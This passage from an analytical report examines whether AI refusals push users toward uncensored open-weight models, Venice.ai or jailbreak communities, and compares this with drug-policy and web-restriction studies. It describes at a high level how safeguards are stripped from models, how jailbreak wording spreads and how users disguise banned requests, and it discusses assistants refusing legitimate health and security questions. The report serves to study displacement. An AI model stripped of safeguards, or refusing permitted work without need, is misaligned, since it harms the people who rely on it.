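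An ordinary user can turn to a model that somebody else has already altered. Free apps can download a compressed copy and run it on a home computer. The AI security firm 10a Labs (2026) found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that 41% of the models it catalogued had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and gaming graphics cards. Other people use a hosted service through a website or phone app, without downloading the model. Some use a bot on the messaging app Telegram, and 10a Labs regards these bots as a route for people with no technical skill. Whoever runs a Telegram bot can read what people send it, while a question about drugs put to a local model stays on the user's own computer.

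Uncensored models answer many more unsafe prompts than ordinary models do, but not all of them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. Some of the failures were nonsense or errors. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used different harmful prompts and found no refusal in 69.3% of replies from uncensored models and 23.1% of those from ordinary ones. A refused user who switches to an uncensored model may therefore go unanswered again, though this is much less likely.

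### Counting the models

All three studies counted models on Hugging Face, but they used different definitions. 10a Labs searched for names and keywords, then had GPT-5 sort the results into altered models, copies and false matches. Lin and colleagues traced how models descend from one another and from training data, and classed a model as uncensored if its relatives suggested it lacked safeguards. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay" and counted repositories, the pages where people publish models, which usually hold one model each.

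| Study | Data up to | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 uncensored models, including copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 repositories |

Most of the uncensored models counted are copies. Lin and colleagues found that 74.5% of the models in their study were compressed versions of other models, and 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each original. These copies make the supply hard to remove. One account that had published 936 of them disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other accounts and websites still offer many of the same models. A refused user who wants an uncensored model next year will probably find one, even if Hugging Face becomes much stricter.

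The number of copies is a poor guide to demand, because three accounts produced 52% of them, partly with automated tools. The largest of the three takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page, which is some sign of real interest, but a single enthusiast can make dozens of requests. 10a Labs's totals are approximate because it didn't check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement.

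### What the downloads count

Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 repositories, but download counts don't reliably show how many people use the models. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. Bots and automated software tests make many such requests. Sokhansanj adds that someone who rents a new server each time they use a model may download it repeatedly. Downloads can also undercount users, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

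Uncensored models account for a small share of open-weight downloads. Their 43.1 million downloads were close to the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. In the same month, September 2025, the Qwen and Llama families together had about 649 million downloads by Lambert and Brand's count.

Lin and colleagues report much higher figures, with an average of 15,461 downloads for each of 11,598 models, or about 179 million in total. But they count models that never had safeguards as well as models that lost them. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are versions of Mistral, GPT-Neo and GPT-J published by the original developers, and these account for about 73 million downloads. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were released before ChatGPT, so they weren't made for people ChatGPT had refused. Researchers and companies also build ordinary products on such models.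 The 20 million downloads of Mistral 7B, the most downloaded model on the list, are therefore weak evidence of demand for uncensored answers.

### Why the supply grew

People published about 89 original uncensored models a month between January 2024 and late 2025, then about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the increase to a new tool that reduced the work of altering a model to a single command, which is a simpler explanation than a reaction to stricter assistants. Nobody had published a model made with the tool in October 2025, but in November people published 132, more than half of that month's total.

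The number of new applications on GitHub, a website for sharing code, rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, before that tool appeared. 10a Labs links this rise to a separate service that made compressed models easy to install. Sokhansanj, whose data end earlier, saw bursts of growth after companies released new open-weight models, since each release gave people something new to alter.

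Refusals still matter to this history, because nobody would remove them if they never got in the way. But they don't explain why growth was fastest after OpenAI had begun replacing hard refusals with safe completions.

### What people use the models for

Many uncensored models have little to do with drugs, self-harm or computer security. Lin and colleagues sorted models by the tags and descriptions that their creators gave them. The table shows eight of the ten categories, and a model can appear in more than one:

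| Advertised use | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

The small share for medical advice doesn't mean that few people ask about health, because people can ask a general model about anything. Some creators offer self-harm as a role-play theme, so the self-harm category isn't limited to people in distress. Still, role-play is a large part of what creators advertise, and most of the commercial websites offer it. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web applications were running uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat and 10 offered help with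 hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one.

Some role-play users may well have switched because a mainstream assistant refused them. As with refused jokes, this doesn't show whether someone with a question about an overdose ends up with worse advice.

Applications on GitHub have a different mix of uses. 10a Labs found 1,643 that use or recommend an uncensored model, of which 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. Only about 6% were for adult role-play or stories. It classed 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as usable for good or harm. GitHub users star projects to bookmark or endorse them, and these applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or an average of seven each, so many are probably personal projects with few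 users.

The malicious applications could reflect the kind of displacement that developers worry about most, in which a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses turns to a tool that won't refuse. But a criminal may also choose such a tool from the start, to avoid leaving records with OpenAI or because it is ready-made for fraud.

The clearest sign that refusals create demand for uncensored models comes from 1,390 models for coding, medicine and offensive security. Lin and colleagues say developers made these because ordinary models are more likely to refuse questions involving sensitive professional knowledge. That fits the experience of the security staff and competition participants whose defensive requests models had refused. But this is evidence about why people build the models, and it doesn't show how many people use them.

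People can use uncensored models alongside ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues found that 71% of the 52 web applications also offered at least one model that was closed or had its safeguards in place, so someone could take a refused question to the uncensored model and use the ordinary one for everything else.

### How many people use Venice.ai?

Venice.ai is one of the largest companies selling uncensored AI to the public. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman founded it in 2024, and it raised $65 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). It markets itself as a private and unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. According to 10a Labs, Venice commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and reports a 2.2% refusal rate for it.

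The company's audience is sizeable, but estimates of it are rough. In March 2026 it had about 50,000 daily users, 1.3 million registered users and 12 million website visits, according to Crypto AI Tracker, an anonymous website that follows cryptocurrency projects. The tracker attributes the visit count to Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. AppGoblin, which estimates app usage, put the Android app at about 35,800 monthly users in early 2026.

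Revenue offers another check. Blockworks' *Venice Token Token Transparency Filing* puts the company's annual revenue rate at more than $70 million and the price of its subscription at $18 a month. If $70 million came entirely from that plan, it would represent

$$\frac{70{,}000{,}000}{18 \times 12} \approx 324{,}000 \text{ subscribers}$$

The real number is probably lower, because the revenue also includes fees from software developers who build on Venice's models.

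Even on generous assumptions, these figures leave most refused users unaccounted for. If ChatGPT refused 1% (an invented figure) of the 40 million people who ask it about healthcare each day, that would be 400,000 people. If all of Venice's 50,000 daily users were among them, Venice would be receiving one in eight. The true share must be far smaller, since Venice's customers also make images, write code and play characters. Other services and local models would add to the total, but people would have to hear of them first, and search engines and Reddit are much more familiar.

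Venice's customers also have reasons to join other than being refused elsewhere. Blockworks' filing lists three problems Venice aims to solve: surveillance, censorship and having to pay for each request. Venice stores conversations on the user's device rather than its own servers, which could appeal to someone with an embarrassing health question even if ChatGPT would have answered it. Others may have come through Venice's cryptocurrency token, because people who lock up tokens can receive credit to use its models.

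Venice also sells access to mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so not every customer uses an uncensored model, and some may be talking to the same kind of model that refused them elsewhere. Crypto AI Tracker reports that 74% of visits to Venice are direct, meaning that people typed the address or used a bookmark, and takes this as a sign that they are returning users. This figure doesn't show why they first came.

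### Jailbreak communities

Someone who tries a jailbreak community's tricks on ChatGPT is persisting with it, as Sam Nelson did when he reworded his questions, but with help from strangers. A community can spread effective wording to people who would never have found it themselves.

The difference between jailbreaking an assistant and switching to a local model affects safety as well as definitions. If a jailbreak works, the answer still comes from the original assistant, so its quality depends on how that assistant behaves once its precautions are bypassed. The provider also keeps the oversight it would lose if the user switched.

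A jailbreak community's size would be a poor measure of how many refused users it absorbs. Some members may be there because they enjoy the puzzle, test models for work or want to follow the subject, while thousands of other people may read a posted jailbreak without joining. An assistant's developer could learn more by measuring how often refused users return with a known jailbreak.

Lin and colleagues studied a related group, people who discuss uncensored models on three underground forums. They found 32 relevant listings, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for paid criminal chatbots. The readers of those 12 wanted to avoid a fee, so they were often leaving another uncensored service.

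Some users also keep trying to get around restrictions on services that advertise few of them. One erotic role-play service had more than 14,000 active users on its Discord chat server. When it banned prompts involving child sexual abuse and began to remove them, some users tried to disguise their requests, as they would on any service with rules.

### Are the answers reliable?

None of the three large studies checked whether uncensored models give correct answers about health. Sokhansanj and Lin's team tested models' willingness to comply with harmful requests, but a reply can comply fully and still get a dose wrong. On HRIPBench, OpenBio-70B answered readily but was often wrong.

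Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove medical knowledge. Sokhansanj cites earlier research in which altered models did almost as well as the originals on general tasks, and regards the rise in errors as small. But Sokhansanj tested only potentially unsafe prompts, so the results can't show how well the models answer ordinary questions about medicines. Some creators do more than remove refusals. Lin and colleagues describe one model trained on 47 datasets, including material for coding, erotic role-play and medical advice.

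A home user is also likely to choose a small model, and small models generally have less factual knowledge than the ones behind ChatGPT. More accurate answers about suicide methods are more dangerous, so the concern there is that an altered model may leave out the crisis line that mainstream chatbots almost always mention.

Tests of factual reliability exist for one product, the chatbot Uncensored AI, but they cover politics and history. Thomas and Schumann (2026), in *Uncensored AI*, report for Euronews that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news and information sources, found the chatbot making several false claims. Its answers included claims that Israeli agents had killed the American activist Charlie Kirk and that Donald Trump had staged attempts on his own life. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X shared screenshots of such answers to support the claims.

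Euronews ran its own test of the chatbot using common European conspiracy theories. The chatbot denied the Holocaust, described the "Great Replacement" of Europeans by migrants as a documented policy and said that the EU rigs elections. It often swore and called people who disagreed "sheep". This tone suggests that its makers did more than remove refusals, which alone would not obviously make a model talk like a conspiracy theorist. The results may therefore reflect this company's choices more than the behavior of uncensored models in general.

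Mainstream chatbots make false claims too. In January, the 11 leading chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. Thomas and Schumann don't give a comparable rate for Uncensored AI, and the questions were different, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Thomas and Schumann also found that Uncensored AI sometimes gave a more careful answer when they repeated a question. If it is as inconsistent about medicines, two people who ask whether the same pills are safe to take together could get opposite answers, and neither would have a reason to doubt theirs.

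## What happens when health services withhold information or supply?

Schools, drug services and drug companies have all withheld information or products, and researchers have sometimes followed the results for years. This research on health services offers more evidence of what happens to people who don't get what they asked for than counts of models and downloads, which reveal little about it.

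Harm reduction services provide information, such as advice about which pills are dangerous to combine, and supplies, such as clean syringes. Advocates often defend the two together. A fentanyl test strip is both, since someone has to supply it but its value is in what the user learns from it.

An assistant can withhold information but not supplies, and people are likely to respond differently to the two. Someone without a clean syringe can't make up for it by reading, and will need another one tomorrow. A fact is easier to replace, because the person has to find it only once and any accurate source will do. But people know when they have no syringe, and they may not know that a warning they never received exists. Evidence about withheld supplies should therefore be considered separately from evidence about withheld information.

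### Abstinence-only sex education

In 1998 the US government began funding programmes that taught school-age children not to have sex outside marriage. By 2007 more than 700 programmes shared up to $50 million a year, according to *Report Released on Four Title V Abstinence Education Programs* (2007), a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS). The worry, similar to the one about AI refusals, is that teenagers told only to abstain may have sex anyway and know less about protecting themselves.

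Mathematica Policy Research tested four of the programmes, in Miami, Milwaukee, Powhatan (Virginia) and Clarksdale (Mississippi), in a randomised trial that Congress had authorised. The sample was 2,057 students, according to the trade article *New data cast doubt on abstinence only programs*. HHS says the final results come from data collected four to six years after the students joined the study. *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (Devaney, Fortson and colleagues, 2007) reports that the programmes had no effect on whether young people abstained from sex, and that participants were no more likely to have unprotected sex.

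The programmes therefore failed in their main aim, but they didn't backfire as critics might expect. One possible explanation is displacement, with pupils learning about contraception from friends, parents, doctors or the internet instead. Another is that the classes made little difference to what pupils knew or did. The trial measured behaviour and knowledge of risks, neither of which shows where pupils got the information that a class left out.

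The trial is also an imperfect test of withholding because an abstinence class doesn't stop pupils from learning about condoms in another lesson. A closer test would compare pupils in an abstinence class with pupils in a comprehensive class, which covers contraception as well as abstinence, and record where else both groups had looked for information. Even then, pupils may not have asked anything, whereas a person whom an assistant refuses already has a question and so has more reason to look elsewhere.

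### What people do with a drug-checking result

Drug checking services analyse a small sample of a drug, tell the person what is in it and offer advice. Studies of these services address withholding indirectly, by examining what people do with information they would otherwise lack. If a result changes nothing, the person would lose little by not receiving it.

*It would really support the wider harm reduction agenda across the board* (Falzon, Parkes and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence as relatively sparse. Most of the evidence on behaviour change comes from services at festivals, whose visitors tend to take drugs occasionally and have few other problems. In studies of fentanyl test strips, recipients say they intend to take precautions. Neither set of findings shows much about what people at high risk go on to do.

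A study in Vancouver took place at an overdose prevention site, where people take drugs on the premises. Among those whose drugs tested positive for fentanyl before they took them, 36% said they would take less. The others may not have been surprised by the result, because in some parts of Canada up to 96% of samples that people expect to be opioids contain fentanyl or a closely related drug.

People who planned to take less also had lower odds of overdosing at the site (odds ratio 0.41, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.89). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of the other visitors overdosed (an invented figure), the odds ratio would imply a rate of about 0.8% among those who planned to take less, with an interval from about 0.4% to 1.8%.

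This is better evidence than a stated intention alone because it connects the intention to an overdose. But it compares people who chose to take less with people who didn't. The first group may have been more careful in other ways, so the difference can't all be attributed to the test result.

Counting only the person who brings in the sample could also understate the benefit, because people often test drugs for others and plan to pass on the results. On the other hand, many have already taken some of the drug before having it tested. Falzon and colleagues found no evidence that drug checking has reduced deaths or hospital admissions across a population, though few evaluations have looked for such an effect.

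### When a warning isn't enough

Falzon's team interviewed 43 people in Scotland between March and September 2021 about services planned for Aberdeen, Dundee and Glasgow. They included 27 professionals, such as police officers and health workers, as well as 11 people who used drugs and five parents. None of the services had opened, so participants described what they expected to happen.

Many doubted that those at highest risk would act on a warning. A charity worker said festivalgoers might throw away a drug that looked too strong, but "This group aren't going to do that." One person who used drugs said people knew street Valium wasn't pharmaceutical and took it anyway, partly because they had so little self-worth.

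Some people couldn't easily follow a warning even if they wanted to. One participant would try other dealers after a bad result, but would go back and buy the original drug if nobody else had any. Others might later act on what they had learned. A parent thought a result might not stop someone that day but could make them think differently on another.

A warning can also attract people to a stronger drug, as one of the men in Connecticut had said of heroin. A Scottish participant said that when somebody overdoses, most people want to know where the drug came from so that they can buy some. But the same participant said they would probably smoke heroin instead of injecting it if a test showed that it was 43% pure, because smoking weak heroin was a waste of money. Knowing that a drug is strong could therefore lead the same person to seek it out and to take it in a less dangerous way.

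These interviews can't show whether drug checking increases drug use overall. The participants with that experience already used drugs, and they described what they or people they knew might do. To learn whether the information encourages anyone to start, researchers would need to follow people who hadn't yet taken the drug and compare places with and without a service.

Several professionals valued the conversation around the test as much as the result. One imagined a person who had taken six pills, thought they didn't work and brought some in for testing. The worker would identify the pills as etizolam, a potent sedative, explain that they hadn't taken effect yet and ask what else the person had taken. A printed result would omit that question, which might prevent an overdose.

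### How a new pill moved people to heroin

The strongest evidence that withholding something sends people to a more dangerous substitute comes from a change in the supply of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused the original pill could crush it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve.

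Purdue made the change nationwide and without public notice. It stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August and began shipping only the new one on 9 August. The timing is therefore clear, but there is no unaffected region to use for comparison. Heroin deaths might have risen after 2010 for other reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the new pill.

In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states to get around this problem. A national household survey had asked people whether, in the past year, they had taken OxyContin without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused. Between 2004 and 2009, the share who said they had ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill moved people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been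 most common.

The basic model was

$$y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \delta_t M_s + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $y_{st}$ is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* and year *t*, and $M_s$ is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the change. $\alpha_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states, $\gamma_t$ accounts for anything that affected every state in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the remaining variation. The main quantity of interest, $\delta_t$, measures how strongly heroin deaths in each year were related to earlier OxyContin misuse, relative to 2009.

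Before the change, $\delta_t$ stayed close to zero, so heroin deaths had followed much the same path in states with high and low misuse. From 2011 it rose, and it kept rising through 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of earlier misuse led to about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. Applied to the gap between Rhode Island and Illinois, that is

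$$(1.15 - 0.26) \times 2.5 \approx 2.2$$

additional deaths per 100,000. The average rate across states before the change was only about 1.1.

Each percentage point of earlier misuse also predicted a 0.8-point fall in OxyContin misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point that misuse fell. This second estimate is less certain, because the fall was only about 0.4 points when measured against the surveys from 2004 to 2007.

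Alpert and colleagues then tested other explanations. Misuse of painkillers in general didn't predict the rise in heroin deaths once they accounted for OxyContin misuse. Cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern, and heroin prices hadn't fallen more in the states with high OxyContin misuse. These checks make it harder to attribute the result to general growth in drug use or to cheap local heroin.

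Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion from monthly data. They used a statistical test to find the month between 2009 and 2011 when each trend most likely changed. Prescribed oxycodone stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the US Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a clear downward break at that time.

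### Did the new pill save lives?

Neither study found that it reduced overdose deaths overall in the first few years. Alpert and colleagues saw some sign of fewer deaths from drugs such as oxycodone, but more from heroin and possibly fentanyl. Evans and colleagues claim in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, but their analysis shows only that the data can't rule out an exact replacement.

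A substitute doesn't have to attract most people to cancel the benefit if it is much more dangerous. Suppose that people who misuse painkillers have a yearly risk *p* of a fatal overdose and heroin users have a risk *h*. If a share *d* of those who give up painkillers move to heroin and the rest stop taking opioids, deaths fall only when

$$d < \frac{p}{h}$$

Evans and colleagues estimate *p* at 0.15% and *h* at 0.5%, which puts the limit at 30%. People who crushed OxyContin probably faced a higher risk than the average person who misused painkillers, so the limit for them may be higher.

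A survey of people entering drug treatment gives some idea of *d*. About a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or nearly a quarter of everyone surveyed, had moved to heroin. Only 3% had stopped misusing drugs altogether. The survey was small. Evans and colleagues put it at 244 people, and Alpert and colleagues at 153. It would also have missed people who gave up OxyContin and never needed treatment, so it probably overstates the share who moved to heroin.

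Most of the others presumably kept taking OxyContin. Every new pill in the country had the physical barrier, but people could still swallow too many, and some went online to share ways around the barrier, much as jailbreak communities share wording.

The availability of heroin also mattered. Evans and colleagues grouped states by how much oxycodone they had received and how many heroin deaths they had before the change, using the deaths as a rough measure of how easy heroin was to find. Combined deaths from opioids and heroin grew more slowly after the change in states where oxycodone use had been high but heroin scarce, but didn't fall relative to their earlier trend in states where both had been high. The same restriction may have saved lives in one state and not in another because of what else people could buy there.

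### What researchers still dispute

The main dispute is over how much of the heroin epidemic the reformulated OxyContin pill caused. Heroin deaths roughly doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues calculate that they would have risen by only 21% without the reformulation, so they attribute as much as 80% of the increase to it. But their calculation relies on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin, which was not true of any real state.

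Heroin use had also begun to rise before 2010, as a 2016 review pointed out. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but argue that an earlier rise can't explain such a sharp change in 2010.

Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, is another possible cause of the rise in heroin deaths. Many people from other states had bought opioids at these clinics before the authorities closed many of them. Alpert and colleagues' result holds when they leave Florida out. Evans and colleagues note that the most important measures took effect in the second half of 2011, after heroin deaths had begun to climb. They estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the later increase in the states that had relied on the clinics.

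Some people switched to another prescription opioid before moving to heroin. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that OxyContin's reformulation also moved people to Opana ER, a similar drug. When the maker of Opana ER reformulated it 18 months later, another wave of people moved to heroin. Earlier studies had attributed this wave to OxyContin's reformulation alone, so the 80% figure probably includes the effects of both reformulations.

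In 2020, experts advising the US Food and Drug Administration said that other changes, including the crackdown on pill mills and an influx of heroin and fentanyl, made it impossible to isolate the effect of the revamped OxyContin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). The newspaper also reports that several studies suggest many people who misused OxyContin switched to generic painkillers or illegal opioids, though switching varied widely between places and groups. The experts' caution is reasonable for the national total, but the timing and the differences between states still strongly suggest that many people moved to heroin.

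The longer-term effects may be worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* links higher OxyContin misuse before the reformulation to larger increases afterward in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine. It suggests that new customers helped illegal drug markets grow and change. If so, the reformulation may also have endangered people who had never taken OxyContin.

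### What carries over to a refused question

The OxyContin case shows that a restriction can cause displacement on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often AI refusals cause it. The two situations differ in how strong the need is, how easy the alternative is to reach, and how much worse that alternative is.

People dependent on an opioid become ill without it, and the need returns every day. Most refused questions involve no such pressure, and someone who is only curious may stop looking. But a person frightened by a pill they have just taken, or someone in withdrawal who wants to know how to stop safely, has much stronger reasons to keep looking and may have the most to lose from a bad answer.

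Users refused by an AI can reach an alternative much more easily than OxyContin users could. Moving from OxyContin to heroin meant finding a dealer and breaking the law, whereas a search engine is free and takes seconds. Many refused users could therefore turn to other sources even if their need is weak. Because the weaker need makes displacement less likely and the easier alternative makes it more likely, the share of OxyContin users who moved to heroin can't be applied to refused users.

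Heroin was also clearly more dangerous than the pill it replaced, whereas a person whose question an assistant refuses may turn to a source that is better or worse than the assistant. They may need that source only once if it gives a correct answer, while people who switch to heroin risk an overdose every time they take it.

People who haven't started misusing a drug may respond differently to restrictions than people who have. Evans and colleagues suggest that the new pill could save lives in the long run by keeping some people from ever misusing opioids, although they roughly estimate that it would prevent only 120 deaths a year. A refusal may likewise do the most good for someone who has no plan and knows of nowhere else to ask. Someone who has already decided to take a drug and has a forum open can turn to the forum instead, much as an OxyContin user who already knew a dealer could turn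 to heroin.

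## Where did users go when online services were restricted?

Restrictions on websites and search engines resemble AI refusals more closely than the change to OxyContin does, because an alternative is usually a few clicks away. They are also useful to study, because they usually start on a known date and search engines publish data on how often people search for the alternatives.

After a site is restricted, these records can show people moving to a rival site, which is displacement, or using a VPN to get back into the same site, which is persistence. Both responses weaken the restriction, but only displacement exposes people to a new source.

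### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is pornographic. By January 2026, 25 US states had active age-verification laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas law 6–3. Critics of these laws predicted that users would move to less regulated sites, much as critics of AI refusals have predicted.

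The two largest pornography sites responded differently to age-verification laws, which allowed researchers to test the prediction. Pornhub complied in Louisiana, where the site learned only whether a visitor was over 18. Later laws required more intrusive checks, such as uploading an ID or scanning a face, and Pornhub blocked all visitors from nearly every state that passed one. XVideos, a Czech site, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

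*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) tracked Google searches for "Pornhub", "XVideos", "VPN" and "porn" from January 2022 to October 2024. The data came from Google Trends, which reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the term's peak in the chosen place and period.

A before-and-after comparison would mislead if searches for Pornhub were already falling nationwide, and no single state perfectly matches Louisiana. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, an average of other places weighted to follow the affected place as closely as possible before the restriction. For Pornhub searches, synthetic Louisiana was about 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, plus small shares of five other states.

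The weights $w_j$ are the ones that minimise

$$\sum_{m} v_m \Big( Y_{1m} - \sum_{j} w_j Y_{jm} \Big)^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $Y_{1m}$ is Louisiana's search level in week *m* before the law, $Y_{jm}$ is the level in state *j*, and $v_m$ lets some weeks count more than others. After the law takes effect, the same weighted average estimates what would have happened in Louisiana without the law. The estimated effect is the average gap between the real Louisiana and the synthetic one.

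The method assumes that searches in the states would have kept rising and falling together without the law, and that the law didn't affect the comparison states. VPNs could break the second assumption, because Google may count a Louisiana VPN user's searches as coming from another state.

States passed their laws at different times, so for the combined results Lang and colleagues used a generalised version of the method. It estimates trends that the states share and how strongly each state follows them. The table shows how searches changed over the first three months of a law, compared with the estimate for no law:

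| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| Porn | +4.3% |

The first two figures make it look as though XVideos replaced nearly everything Pornhub lost, but they are percentages of different totals. Pornhub had about three times as many searches as XVideos before the laws. If XVideos had 1 unit of searches and Pornhub had 3, the combined total went from 4 to

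$$3 \times 0.49 + 1 \times 1.481 \approx 2.95$$

Searches for Pornhub fell by 1.53 units and searches for XVideos rose by 0.48, so XVideos picked up just under a third of the lost searches. Lang and colleagues similarly estimate that the net fall was about two-thirds of the fall for Pornhub alone. They also write that people adapted mainly by moving to sites without age checks, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. The people behind the remaining searches could have gone to smaller sites, used a VPN or given up.

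The two sites make up only about 40% of the market, so the one-third figure isn't an estimate of the displacement share. Searches also differ from visits, because people who know a site's address don't need to search for it. In worldwide traffic data, searches rose and fell closely with visits (correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos). But firms that complied with the laws have reported losing 80% or more of their traffic, much more than the fall in searches.

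More than half of the three-month increase in VPN searches came in the first month. People may have searched once, installed a VPN and had no reason to search again, so the searches don't show how many kept using one. A paper from the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, quotes a warning that some VPNs, especially free ones, have serious privacy and security problems. A user who kept visiting the same site through one of these VPNs could therefore become less safe.

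Unlike in the other states, Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, where users could pass a fairly anonymous age check. Searches for Pornhub fell by about 35 points on Google's scale in Louisiana and 34 across all the states in the study. Searches for XVideos rose by about 24 points in Louisiana and 28 across all the states. The check seems to have reduced searches for Pornhub about as much as a complete block. VPN searches rose by 5 points in Louisiana, which might have been due to chance, and by 13 across all the states. People may be less willing to install a VPN when they can pass a simple check instead, but the evidence for this comes from only one state.

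Lang and colleagues tested whether the results depended on their choices by running 3,200 variations of the analysis, 800 for each term. The direction of the change was the same in nearly all variations for the two sites and in 81% for VPNs. The exceptions all came from measuring the change from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same main figures.

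The study can't show whether the laws protected children, because Google Trends doesn't separate users by age. Most of the people who moved may have been adults who didn't want to show ID or who could no longer open Pornhub. A study of AI refusals would have the same problem if it counted everyone who left but couldn't identify the vulnerable people the refusals were meant to protect.

### Blocking searches for child abuse material

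In July 2013, the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to stop people from using their search engines to find child sexual abuse material. In November, both companies announced that they were removing such material from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings. The search engines stayed open for everything else, unlike the sites that age-verification laws affected.

Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, compiled 72 search terms closely associated with the material and used Google Trends to track them from January 2011 to August 2014. Steel compared them with 100 terms for adult pornography to detect any general change in how people search for sexual content.

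Searches for abuse material fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography stayed steady. Steel then checked whether people had moved to Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar controls. Searches for the same terms on Yandex did not change. Yandex is much smaller than Google, so if even a small part of Google's lost searches had moved there, they should have caused a noticeable jump.

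Some people were already using Yandex for this purpose before the block. A Yandex search from the United States was 33 times as likely as the average Yandex search to use one of these terms. Steel's terms were all in English, which would raise the figure for an English-speaking country, but the equivalent figure for adult pornography was only 2.4. Use of the terms on Yandex didn't grow after the block, so Steel infers that these people had found Yandex earlier, not because of the block.

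Steel's data can't show which part of the campaign reduced the searches. Searches began to fall in July, four months before the companies announced their measures, although Steel also writes that the companies introduced controls in the middle of the year. Some people may have stopped because the searches no longer worked. The publicity, or a message telling them the material was illegal, may have frightened others.

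The study also didn't track Tor, a network that hides users' identity and location, or peer-to-peer networks, where people exchange files directly. The results rule out a large move to Yandex, an obvious alternative, but the most determined users could have moved to Tor or peer-to-peer networks undetected. Steel concludes that the blocking was an effective deterrent but acknowledges that the data can't separate people who stopped looking from people who moved to these networks.

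Google has since revised the warning it shows for searches for child sexual abuse material. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) reports that the new version deterred some of these searches. The researchers had only three weeks of data from before the change. They warn that the effect may not last, and that some people may have moved to other search engines or the dark web.

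### Communities that left Reddit

A restriction can also lead a whole community to move. Reddit sanctioned r/The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump's supporters, and r/Incels, a community for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both communities created their own websites and urged members to move there. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) studied whether moving made these communities less active or more extreme.

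The researchers compared each community before and after its move. They used a regression discontinuity analysis to look for a sudden change at the time of the move, so that they wouldn't mistake a slow trend already under way for an effect of the move. They measured daily activity and the content of posts across each community, and examined how individual users changed.

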